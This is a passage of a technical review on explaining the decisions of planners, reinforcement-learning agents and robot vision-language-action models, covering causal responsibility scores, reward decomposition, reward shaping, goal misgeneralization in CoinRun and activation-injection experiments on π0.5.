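The formal method gives exact answers when the robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead and every variable has a finite set of possible values. The value of a state then depends only on the values of states one step later. The variables form layers ending with the action, and the algorithm can work back from the action one layer at a time. Rewards and probabilities are continuous, so the analyst must first convert them to a finite set of values, and the precision of the answer is limited by how finely they are divided.

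If the robot plans without a fixed end, the equations can form loops. For example, the values of the corridor and the depot may depend on each other because the robot can drive in both directions. Nashed and colleagues break the loops by ignoring states beyond a chosen number of steps and keeping only influences from more distant states on nearer ones. The resulting model is approximate and can miss a cause that acts through a path they removed. The state-factor model avoids this problem because it has no equations for values. It is exact for any MDP with discrete states.

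Exact answers may take too long to compute, even where they are possible. A robot with eight state factors and 20 values for each has 20⁸ possible states, or about 26 billion. Testing rewards or transitions takes even more computation, because the robot's choice must be recalculated for every combination. In tests on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land between two flags, the time for exact answers grew steeply with the number of factors and values.

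The Monte Carlo version of MeanRESP is a practical alternative that tries random candidates, witness sets and values instead of all of them. It was far faster in the same tests. It never reports a false cause within the model, because each positive result is an actual example that meets the definition, but it can miss causes. If a candidate's true score is ρ, the chance of missing it after n independent samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 100 samples, that chance is at most 0.6% for a score of 0.05 and 37% for a score of 0.01.

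The sampler can therefore miss causes that work only in combination, which tend to have low scores. Limiting the size of the witness sets also saves time, because step 2 has to check every subset of the witnesses. However, the limit rules out any cause that needs more witnesses than it allows.

### How the scores differ from Shapley values

Many tools for explaining neural networks use Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Such a tool starts from the average output over all possible inputs and reveals the actual inputs one at a time. It credits each input with the resulting change in the expected output, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

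The original zone, with its penalty and normal floor, shows the difference. Let the output be 1 for the detour and 0 for the short way, and suppose the four combinations of penalty value and floor are equally likely. The robot takes the detour in three of them, so the average output is 3/4.

| | Penalty of 5 | Normal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| MeanRESP score | 1/2 | 0 |

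The Shapley values add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual output and the average output. The normal floor gets a negative value because it makes the detour less likely. MeanRESP gives it zero because changing the floor never switches the robot from the detour to the short way.

Nashed and colleagues claim to prove that a variable's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility score under MeanRESP. The floor variable is a counterexample, because its Shapley value is below zero and its responsibility score is zero. The proof does not account for cases that fail condition B, which MeanRESP discards but Shapley values include, sometimes as negative amounts.

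Shapley values show how far each input moved the output away from the average, while MeanRESP shows which inputs could have changed the action. An owner who wants a different route therefore needs MeanRESP. An engineer who wants to know what pushes the robot towards or away from the detour may find the negative Shapley value useful.

The researchers also compared the methods on 60 states from each of four tasks: Lunar Lander, a taxi game, blackjack and highway driving. They used only state factors as possible causes. Across the tasks, the correlation between responsibility scores and Shapley values ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. The lists of top causes differed by roughly 10–20% on average.

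Two versions of MeanRESP didn't agree with each other any better. One uses an older definition by Halpern and Pearl, which checks condition B only with all the witnesses changed at once. Its scores had correlations of 0.39 to 0.80 with the newer version's. The choice between causal definitions therefore matters about as much as the choice between a causal definition and Shapley values, so choosing a causal definition doesn't settle which reasons a robot should give.

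### What people thought of the explanations

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies about a simulated car that changes lanes and speeds on a highway. In the first, 189 people watched three clips and, after each one, ranked seven explanations by how well each would help someone understand the car. Three came from older methods, which look for important state factors, rewards or transitions without a formal test of causes. Four came from the new framework, one each for state factors, rewards, transitions and future states. All seven used the same template, with the word "because".

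When an older method offered the same type of explanation, people preferred the causal method's version. They liked causal explanations about state factors and future states best, and ranked those about rewards and transitions below even the older method's explanations about state factors. All of these differences were highly significant.

The result shows that the causal method picks reasons that people find helpful, but its explanations sometimes contained more information than the older method's. In one example, the only reason the older method gave for a lane change was that the car was in the left lane. The causal method added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People may simply have preferred the fuller answer. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped them predict the car's behaviour.

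The low ranking of rewards and transitions is awkward for an owner who has to choose between lifting a penalty and repairing a floor. "There was a sign ahead" is easier to picture than a reward, but it is true whether the penalty or the floor is the cause, so it doesn't help the owner choose.

In the second study, 199 people each saw eight clips, each with one explanation from the causal framework. In half of the design they took the role of a passenger with no control over the car, and in the other half that of a driver who could ask to take over. They rated on a five-point scale how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and how necessary it was.

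The roles made a significant difference only for explanations about future states (p = 0.005). The difference for rewards was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Ratings of trust, understanding and necessity were positively correlated (0.50 to 0.77). Drivers were least likely to say they would take over after reading an explanation about state factors, and apparently most likely after one about rewards.

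People most often agreed "somewhat" that the explanations helped. But everyone received explanations, so the study didn't measure how much people would have trusted the car without them. Nashed and colleagues also acknowledge that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the simulation wasn't very realistic.

### From planners to trained networks

For a planner with an explicit model, the method shows what the robot would do, even if its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the owners have repaired the soft floor, but nobody has updated the robot's model. The explanation "I went round because the floor is slow" would then be wrong about the floor, but it would correctly identify the number in the model that caused the detour. The owners could fix the robot by correcting that number.

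The causal model also has to match the planner's actual calculation. Many planners save time by searching only some of the possible futures. If the robot never examined the shorter route, an explanation based on the equations for a complete solution may include a penalty that did not affect its choice.

The method explains the robot's choices but not their outcomes. If the wheels slip and the robot ends up in the zone, the method can explain why the robot chose the move but not why it slipped that time.

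A trained network usually has no separate numbers for rewards and transitions, so only the state-factor model is useful here, as Nashed and colleagues note. Testing the penalty would mean retraining the network. Trying eleven values from 0 to 10, with five training runs for each, would require 55 networks for one variable.

Unlike a predicate summary, MeanRESP intervenes on the network's input, so it can change the sign and the yellow floor separately even if they always appeared together during training. If the network responds only to the yellow floor, the floor has a responsibility of 1 and the sign has none. If either is enough to make the robot turn, each is a witness for the other, and both have a responsibility of 1/2.

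The method works best when the network receives a short list of factors, as in the four tasks the researchers used to compare Shapley values. With camera images, it is much harder to change only one feature and keep the scene realistic.

*Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that needs only a model that can predict the probabilities of future states. CEMA samples alternative futures from this model and uses them to rank the causes of a decision. A learned world model might fill that role for a robot whose transition function is unknown, though the robot's network may not use the world model when it acts.

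Explaining the behaviour of robot teams requires a suitable definition of cause as well as a better predictor. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) finds that some well-known definitions can give counter-intuitive causes when several agents act over time, and proposes one that better accounts for how each agent's actions depend on the others'. For example, if one delivery robot takes a detour because another has blocked the corridor, changing the first robot's action while holding the second's fixed may produce a situation that could never arise.

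## Splitting the reward, and controllers that do not pursue it

A trained network usually has no separate number for the zone penalty, but its designers can train it to produce one. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) split the reward into named types, such as penalties for using fuel and for crashing. The agent learns to estimate the future total of each type separately, so an engineer can see which types favor each action and which count against it.

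### Comparing actions part by part

If every reward is a sum of rewards of different types c, every Q-value is a sum too:

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)  and  Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it prefers action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one from the other for each type:

Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

For the delivery robot in the original zone, with a penalty and a normal floor, this gives:

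| | Delivery | Steps | Zone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Short way | 10 | −2 | −5 | 3 |
| Difference | 0 | −2 | +5 | +3 |

The detour costs 2 more points in steps but saves 5 in the zone. The zone is therefore enough to explain the choice.

Some reward functions have more than ten types of reward, and a chart of all of them is hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation lists only MSX⁺, the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d, the sum of the disadvantages. For the delivery robot, d is 2 and MSX⁺ contains only the zone.

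A companion set, MSX⁻, shows why all of those advantages were needed. Suppose a bigger robot's detour gains 6 points for the zone, 4 for noise and 1 for floor wear, but loses 7 for steps and 1 for battery use. The disadvantages total d = 8, and the zone and noise together outweigh them with 10 points. Without noise, the smaller of the two advantages, only 6 points remain. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds this remainder, which here is the steps alone. The explanation leaves out floor wear and battery use.

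The comparison also separates the penalty from the slow floor. With a slow floor and no penalty, the detour's advantage is 2 points for steps and 0 for the zone. With both, it is 2 for steps and 5 for the zone, so either is enough to keep the robot out. But "steps +2" doesn't show why the short way takes longer, which could be because the floor is soft or because the corridor is long.

A part of the reward can also cause a choice when the comparison shows a difference of zero for it. Suppose the robot stands at a fork, and the right-hand corridor takes 5 steps. The left-hand one leads after 1 step to the edge of the zone, where the robot can cross in 2 more steps and incur the penalty, or go round in 5. With the penalty in place it would go round, so turning left would take 6 steps and the robot turns right. The comparison shows an advantage of 1 for steps and 0 for the zone. But if the owners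 lift the penalty, turning left takes 3 steps, and the robot turns left. The penalty caused the right turn by deterring the robot from crossing the zone, although neither total includes that crossing. A formal search for causes in a planner would find this cause, because it recomputes the policy after each change.

### Training the parts together

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains the estimate for each reward type as if no other type existed. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can fail in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. An HRA agent directly below the treasure kept moving into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold estimate was based on fetching the gold next, and its treasure estimate was based on taking the treasure next. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so hitting the wall seemed to keep both rewards available.

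Their own method, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total over all types. It then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action:

Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α (r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) − Q_c(s,a))

For Q-values stored in a table, each part provably converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In Cliffworld, which is small enough for the correct values to be calculated, the network version's error fell to nearly zero, while HRA's stayed large.

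They also split the reward for Lunar Lander into crashing, landing safely, two kinds of fuel and four "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The four cover the lander's angle, its speed, its distance from the pad and whether its legs touch the ground. Close to the ground, speed and distance dominated the explanation, although one would expect avoiding a crash to matter most there. The crash penalty and landing bonus hardly affected the agent's choices there or at most other points.

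Splitting the reward also exposed a training fault. HRA's networks predicted large positive totals for reward types that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, which sometimes produced small positive values early on that later updates amplified. An engineer looking only at total Q-values would have been unlikely to notice the fault.

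The HRA agent chooses an action by adding up its forecasts, so even the mistaken ones are faithful to its choices in that respect. A chart of the forecasts correctly shows why the agent drove into the wall, but not what would happen to it there.

### Tests with people

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether such charts help people recognise an agent's priorities. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play Ms. Pac-Man, with different reward settings. One driver, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane.

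Participants saw an agent in a handful of situations and judged which of two rewards it prioritized. Half saw situations sampled at random from the agent's runs, and the others saw situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states where the choice of action matters most. In each group, some watched short videos, while others saw still images with a chart of the reward parts.

After screening, the studies had 127 participants for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. People with charts did significantly better in both. HIGHLIGHTS helped people without charts in Ms. Pac-Man but not on the highway. Adding it to the charts brought no significant overall gain, though it may have helped when comparisons were close. When asked about "Fast and Furious", people with charts and HIGHLIGHTS got 55% of the comparisons right, against 44% with charts and random situations, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS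 videos and 18% with random videos.

The question suited the charts very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. People had to rank the rewards, and the chart displayed a number for each one. They did not have to predict what the agent would do. The agents learned with HRA, so some of the forecasts may have been wrong in the way Juozapaitis and colleagues describe.

The priorities of one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents depended on the layout of the maze as well as the reward per item, so reading the reward function isn't enough to explain them. The agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them.

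### Robots working near people

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, Iucci (2021) applied both reward decomposition and Hayes and Shah's policy queries to a simulated warehouse robot. A navigation program steers the robot, and a trained network multiplies its speed by one of twelve factors, from 0 (stop) to 1.4. The five reward types concern nearby obstacles, speed, progress towards the goal, collisions and whether the robot is turning towards an obstacle.

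In one case the robot chose a factor of 0.9, and Iucci compared this with slowing down to 0.2. The obstacle and speed rewards together outweighed the disadvantage in the direction reward, so the minimal explanation included those three rewards and left out progress towards the goal.

Iucci's charts seem to show the reward function's scores for a single step instead of the network's Q-values. In the same situation, a factor of 0.4 had the highest total. A robot that picks the highest Q-value would always take the top action on a chart of its own Q-values, but after training this one took the best-scoring action only 44% of the time and one of the best three 62% of the time, compared with 8% and 25% by chance. The remaining choices may not be mistakes, because a robot that plans ahead should sometimes give up points now to earn more later. A chart of single-step rewards helps an engineer check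 the reward function, and Iucci used it to balance the parts, but it doesn't show the values the network used to choose its actions.

Another obstacle is that many robots have nothing to split. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, point out that most robot tasks reward only success or failure. They therefore design rewards around the properties of objects. Their robot arm has to pick up cubes in a set order of colours, and learns one map of Q-values for colour and another for shape. In one scene, it chose a blue cube over a red one:

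| | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Difference | +0.540 | −0.229 | +0.311 |

Colour is the minimal sufficient explanation. Lu and colleagues pass numbers like these to a language model, which answers questions about them in plain English. The prompt printed in their paper gives the chosen cube's difference in shape from another blue cube as −0.09, but the values give +0.09. With the wrong sign, the chosen cube would appear worse on both counts. Mistakes like this are easy to miss once the language model turns the numbers into fluent sentences.

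Designers normally have to choose the split before training starts, as Milani and colleagues note. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a language model to rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns named parts. The system then runs the trained controller in a simulator and records how much of each part the controller earns at each moment. This works for controllers that never learned separate Q-values, if the reward code and a simulator are available. The resulting totals show what the controller's actions lead to, regardless of why it chose them.

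### When each reward arrives

Each reward part is still a sum over the whole future, so "delivery 10" doesn't show whether the parcel arrives in two steps or four. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits Q-values by time instead, and can combine this with a split by type. For the delivery robot, the short way gives −6 and then 9, while the detour gives −1 three times and then 9.

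Their method learns a separate value Q_h for each horizon h, which is the discounted reward to expect over the next h steps. A horizon of 4 builds on the estimate for a horizon of 3:

Q_h(s,a) ← Q_h(s,a) + α (r + γ Q_{h−1}(s′,a′) − Q_h(s,a))

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. Subtracting Q₃ from Q₄ and undoing the discount gives the reward expected in the fourth step. The agent can learn these values for actions its policy would not take, which allows comparing an action with a foil.

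The same procedure works for events. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value at a step is the probability that it happens at that step. Yau and colleagues' maps add these probabilities over steps to give an agent's expected number of visits to each state.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and deliver after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, and pick up the passenger only from about step 18. The forecast revealed a threshold the policy had learned. Even with 10 units, the forecast showed some chance of refuelling, because the taxi heads for the petrol station if traffic delays it early on.

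Traffic is part of the transition function, so these forecasts include causes that a list of rewards would leave out. They would also reflect the delivery robot's slow floor by predicting a later delivery.

Compared with exact calculations, the forecasts had mean squared errors of at most 0.0006, but some individual errors were large. Depending on the event, the largest error in a probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for other actions. Explaining why the policy did not choose an action relies on the forecasts for those other actions, so an explanation could occasionally be badly wrong.

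### Different rewards, same behaviour

All these methods start from a known reward function. An observer can't work out the reward function from the robot's behaviour alone. Any zone penalty above 2 makes the delivery robot go round the zone, so its route doesn't show whether the penalty is 3 or 300.

Watching the robot in other situations narrows the range. Suppose an observer knows that a delivery earns 10 points and each step loses 1. If the robot takes a detour of 6 steps but crosses the zone when the detour is 8 steps, the penalty must be between 4 and 6. Without those two numbers, the observer learns less, because doubling every reward would not change the robot's choices.

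Another ambiguity survives however many situations the observer tries. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that designers can add a certain kind of shaping reward without changing which policies are best. It uses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as a rough guess at how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

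F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains a position's potential when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves, so over a whole trip everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Suppose the designers give the position inside the zone a potential of 20 and every other position 0. With the penalty in place, entering the zone now earns −6 + 20 = 14 points, and the next step earns 9 − 20 = −11. The short way is still worth 3 and the detour 6, so the robot takes the detour despite the 14 points for entering the zone. If the starting position had a potential of 4, both Q-values would fall by 4, and the difference would still be 3.

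Shaping therefore prevents rewards from being inferred from behaviour, but it doesn't change the comparison between two actions. If the designers treat shaping as a separate reward type, its total is −Φ(s) for every action, so its difference between two actions is zero and the other differences are unchanged. This makes the Lunar Lander result more informative, because shaping rewards that dominate a comparison either don't have this form or have totals that the network has estimated wrongly.

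*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which has a pre-trained model supply the potentials, notes that in tasks that end, the guarantee requires the final states to have a potential of zero. If they do, even a poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy in tasks that end. When the zone has neither a penalty nor a slow floor, the short way is worth 8 and the detour 6. With 2 extra points per step, the short way is worth 12 and the detour 14, because the detour takes more steps.

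Shaping can also affect a robot that hasn't finished learning. For Q-learning, it has the same effect as starting every Q-value at Φ(s) and training without shaping. Shaping may therefore help explain the choices of a half-trained controller, even if it would make no difference to a fully trained one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how far several kinds of data, including demonstrations and people's preferences between recorded trips, can narrow down the reward function. Many reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data.

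### An agent that ignored the coin

Knowing the reward function isn't enough to explain a controller's behavior either, because a trained network may pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin.

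The only reward is 10 points for the coin. During training, the levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The explanation that it runs right to get the coin would have fitted its training perfectly.

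The researchers also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more variation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. So an explanation of what the original agent learned has to include where the coin was during training as well as the reward.

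An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. To estimate how often, Langosco and colleagues counted how many invisible coins such an agent would collect. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. However, *CoinRun* (2023) warns that a small advantage like this may only show that an agent has become better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

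The claim that the agent runs right was also a hypothesis, because the agent might have been heading for the end wall. The researchers tested this by letting it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The test also showed that the agent's actions did not follow its own estimates of reward. The agent had learned with an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, chooses the actions and another, the critic, estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. On 950 images from different parts of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimate peaked when the agent was touching the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back.

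*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to actor-critic algorithms by splitting the critic's estimate. In a Q-learning robot, the parts add up to the number that determines the action. In an actor-critic robot, they explain only the critic, and in CoinRun the actor's behavior did not match the critic. The critic's parts can still help engineers diagnose problems in training.

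Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from ordinary incompetence because the agent stays capable but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. To make the distinction precise, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it had no goal. In a small grid world, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger tasks.

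A visual cue can mislead an agent in the same way as a position. The researchers trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow objects, and did not favour colour. The delivery robot that responds to the yellow floor instead of the sign would be a similar case. Blüml and colleagues' Pong agents (2025) followed the opponent's paddle, which shows that such shortcuts also arise in an ordinary game that was not set up to produce them.

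### Controllers without a reward

A robot that learned from demonstrations may never have received any reward. Methods that infer rewards from an expert's choices can still calculate one that fits. For the robot that copied human drivers, such a method could infer a penalty above 2, although the drivers were only following their manager's orders. This penalty summarises the drivers' choices, and editing it would not change the robot's route.

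The truthful content of a reward-based explanation thus depends on the controller. For a planner, the explanation can describe the decision itself. For a Q-learning robot with separate estimates, it can state that the robot's zone estimate favoured the detour by 5 points, even if that estimate is wrong.

If a network only outputs actions, an explanation based on the reward can describe only how the network was trained. Even if retraining shows that a penalty led the robot to take a detour, the robot may not estimate penalties at all.

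The owners' rewards can justify the route taken by the robot that copied human drivers, but they can't explain why the robot chose it. The justification would be just as good if the robot had chosen the route at random.

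## Replaying a robot model's internal activity to find what drives its movements

A robot that learned from demonstrations may have no reward that could explain its actions, so an explanation has to identify the cues it learned to respond to, which can be the wrong ones. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) imagines two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on recordings, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

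The demonstrator's braking turns on the light, but the light causes the network to brake. Switching on the light would make the network brake without affecting the demonstrator. Finding what caused the demonstrator's actions therefore takes a separate experiment from finding what causes the network's.

Measuring accuracy on recordings doesn't reveal the problem. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action on the screen in Pong, their network predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cite a result from a driving simulator, where a network that saw the car's past positions predicted better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then experiment to find which inputs it should use. They either ask the expert about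 situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or run the network with each subset and compare the rewards.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as "a standing hazard of imitation learning", and gives VLAs that barely respond to changes in their instructions as an example. An object's usual location can mislead a robot arm in the same way as the brake light. If the soup can stood in the same place in every demonstration, the arm could succeed either by finding the can or by returning to that place.

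### Injecting one task's activity into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried to tell these two possibilities apart. Their main model is π0.5, a VLA in which a vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a connected 18-layer "action expert" generates the next 50 movements. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

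Their method, activation injection, works like this:

1. The robot completes task A while the researchers record the activations of certain layers at every step.
2. They put the robot in the scene for task B and give it task B's instruction.
3. At each step, the network processes the new images and instruction, but the researchers overwrite the chosen layers' activations with those from the same step of task A.
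4. The rest of the network finishes the calculation, the robot moves, and the process repeats until the recording runs out.

In symbols, for layer ℓ at step t:

H_B(ℓ,t) ← H_A(ℓ,t)

In the main experiment on π0.5, Grant and colleagues overwrote the activity in the last two layers of the action expert at all 50 movement positions. They reasoned that a network with a concept of the task would apply it to the new scene and go to the object there, while a network that replays coordinates would follow the path from task A.

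To score the result, they compare each movement under injection with the movements from ordinary runs of the two tasks. Cosine similarity is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

A step counts for A if Δ is above 0.05 and for B if it is below −0.05. Anything in between is a tie. The override rate is the share of non-tied steps that count for A. If 38 of 100 steps count for A, 2 count for B and 60 are ties, the override rate is 38/40, or 95%, although only 38% of all steps clearly resembled A.

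| Model | Runs | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0% |

For π0.5, ties make up 0.3% of steps, and counting them leaves the rate at 99.6%. The other high rates are less reliable. Counting every step with Δ above zero, and keeping ties in the total, gives 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 39.5% for X-VLA. For GR00T N1.5, a measure based on the gripper's velocity gives 6.7%. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two experiments, which gave 78.6% for injection into its action expert and 25.6% for injection into its vision-language model.

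The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm that had learned seven tabletop tasks. When they injected activity from a block-stacking run, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected activity from the toy task, the arm moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs, although the instruction was to stack blocks. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 runs.

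Then they moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs with injection, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air, or on another block if one was there.

### Why a replay can succeed with any controller

Once the last two layers of the action expert hold recorded values, the current camera image has almost no way to influence the arm. The only other input is the random noise that π0.5 refines into each set of movements over ten rounds. Grant and colleagues found in simulation that if they also reused the noise from the recording, the network reproduced the recorded action exactly. They reused the noise on the real arm too.

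The experiment is therefore close to playing back recorded motor commands. If somebody recorded activations from the last layers of the delivery robot's network as it went round the zone, then injected them in an empty corridor, the robot would make the same turns and hit the wall. This would happen whether it normally responds to the sign, the yellow floor or a memorised route. The high override rate shows that the injected activations are sufficient to produce the path, but not that π0.5 normally works by replaying paths. The 50 runs with the moved object don't show that either, because the arm couldn't use what the camera saw.

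Several controls rule out other explanations but don't close this gap. Random activations of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 simulated runs, which is about chance, and produced the wrong task in only 1 of 48 runs on the real arm. The effect therefore depends on the content of the recording and not just on disturbing the network, but that would also be true if the recording only played back a fixed sequence of movements.

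Injecting the recording at partial strength is more informative, because the network's own response to the scene still contributes. With an equal mixture of recorded and current activations, 34 of 35 runs followed task A. With a quarter from the recording, only 4 did, and 19 still completed task B. In the equal mixture, the current activations could have moved the arm towards the object in view, but they mostly didn't. However, mixing activations this late resembles averaging two movements, and the arm may soon have reached positions from which the network had never learned to continue.

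Another control showed that a high override rate can't establish that the arm followed the recorded path. When the researchers injected the recorded steps in a shuffled order, which removes the path, the rate fell only from 100% to 87%. Comparing whole paths, with allowance for differences in speed, gives better evidence. The arm's path was closer to task A's in 87% of 338 runs, but in only 46% of the runs with long tasks.

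In the control most relevant to ordinary behaviour, Grant and colleagues moved the object but injected nothing, and the arm reached the object in its new position. They do not give the number of runs for this comparison, but they conclude that the locking to coordinates "belongs to the injected program". The uninjected controller could use its camera to find the object, at least over 10–15 cm.

### Moving objects without injecting anything

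Larger changes give a different result. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five LIBERO tasks, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs almost always closed it where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

In those scenes, the arm could be returning to the old place because the scene looked familiar or because the instruction named a familiar object. To separate the two, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the place from the scene's original task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same behavior in other tests that pair a familiar scene with a new but feasible instruction. π0.5 and two related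 models instead mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so the instruction determined which remembered location they went to.

The instruction can reach π0.5's action expert in two ways. It can influence how the model processes the images, which helps the model locate the named object, or the action expert can read the words directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each connection in turn, using a stricter count that excluded cases where the moved object stood in another task's usual place:

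| Blocked connection | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| From the instruction to the images | 0 of 200 |
| From the instruction to the action expert | 64 of 200 |

π0.5 therefore does use its camera to find the named object, but the direct connection often pulls the arm back to the old place. When the objects stood where they had in training, blocking the direct connection still left 199 of 200 successful reaches, because both connections pointed to the same spot.

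These results are better evidence of how π0.5 normally works than a replay is, because blocking a connection adds nothing from another run. Blocking could also disrupt the network more generally, but such disruption would be unlikely to more than double the number of correct reaches. In a larger test, strengthening the first connection's effect while removing the second's, without retraining, raised the share of correct reaches from 22.0% to 52.6%. This change didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the model already had trouble locating by name.

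Distance probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the real-arm results. In another LIBERO test, which left the objects' original positions empty, π0.5 reached every object moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20–30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. In the real-arm test, objects had moved 10–15 cm, though the robot and its training were different.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found a similar mixture of memory and vision. π0.5 followed an object when they shifted it by 10 cm, but often went to the wrong object after they swapped objects. In all nine runs that combined the two changes, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position. They describe such failures as "neither fixed-coordinate replay nor a complete loss of visual feedback". The arm picks a familiar movement, then adjusts it using its camera.

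Chen and colleagues also ran an injection experiment at an earlier point in the network. The action expert still calculated the movements, but they replaced the information it receives from the vision-language model with information from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs with π0.5 and 121 of 200 with GR00T N1.7, compared with none in the controls. Neither model completed the other task in any run. Because the replacement included the other task's opening camera images, the arm again had no current view, so the experiment can't show how the models normally combine the instruction with the live scene.

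### What the instruction contributes

Grant and colleagues also gave the models an empty instruction. LIBERO groups its tasks into suites. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction shows which one to do, while in the other suites the scene usually gives the task away. Each entry shows the success rate with the correct instruction, then with none:

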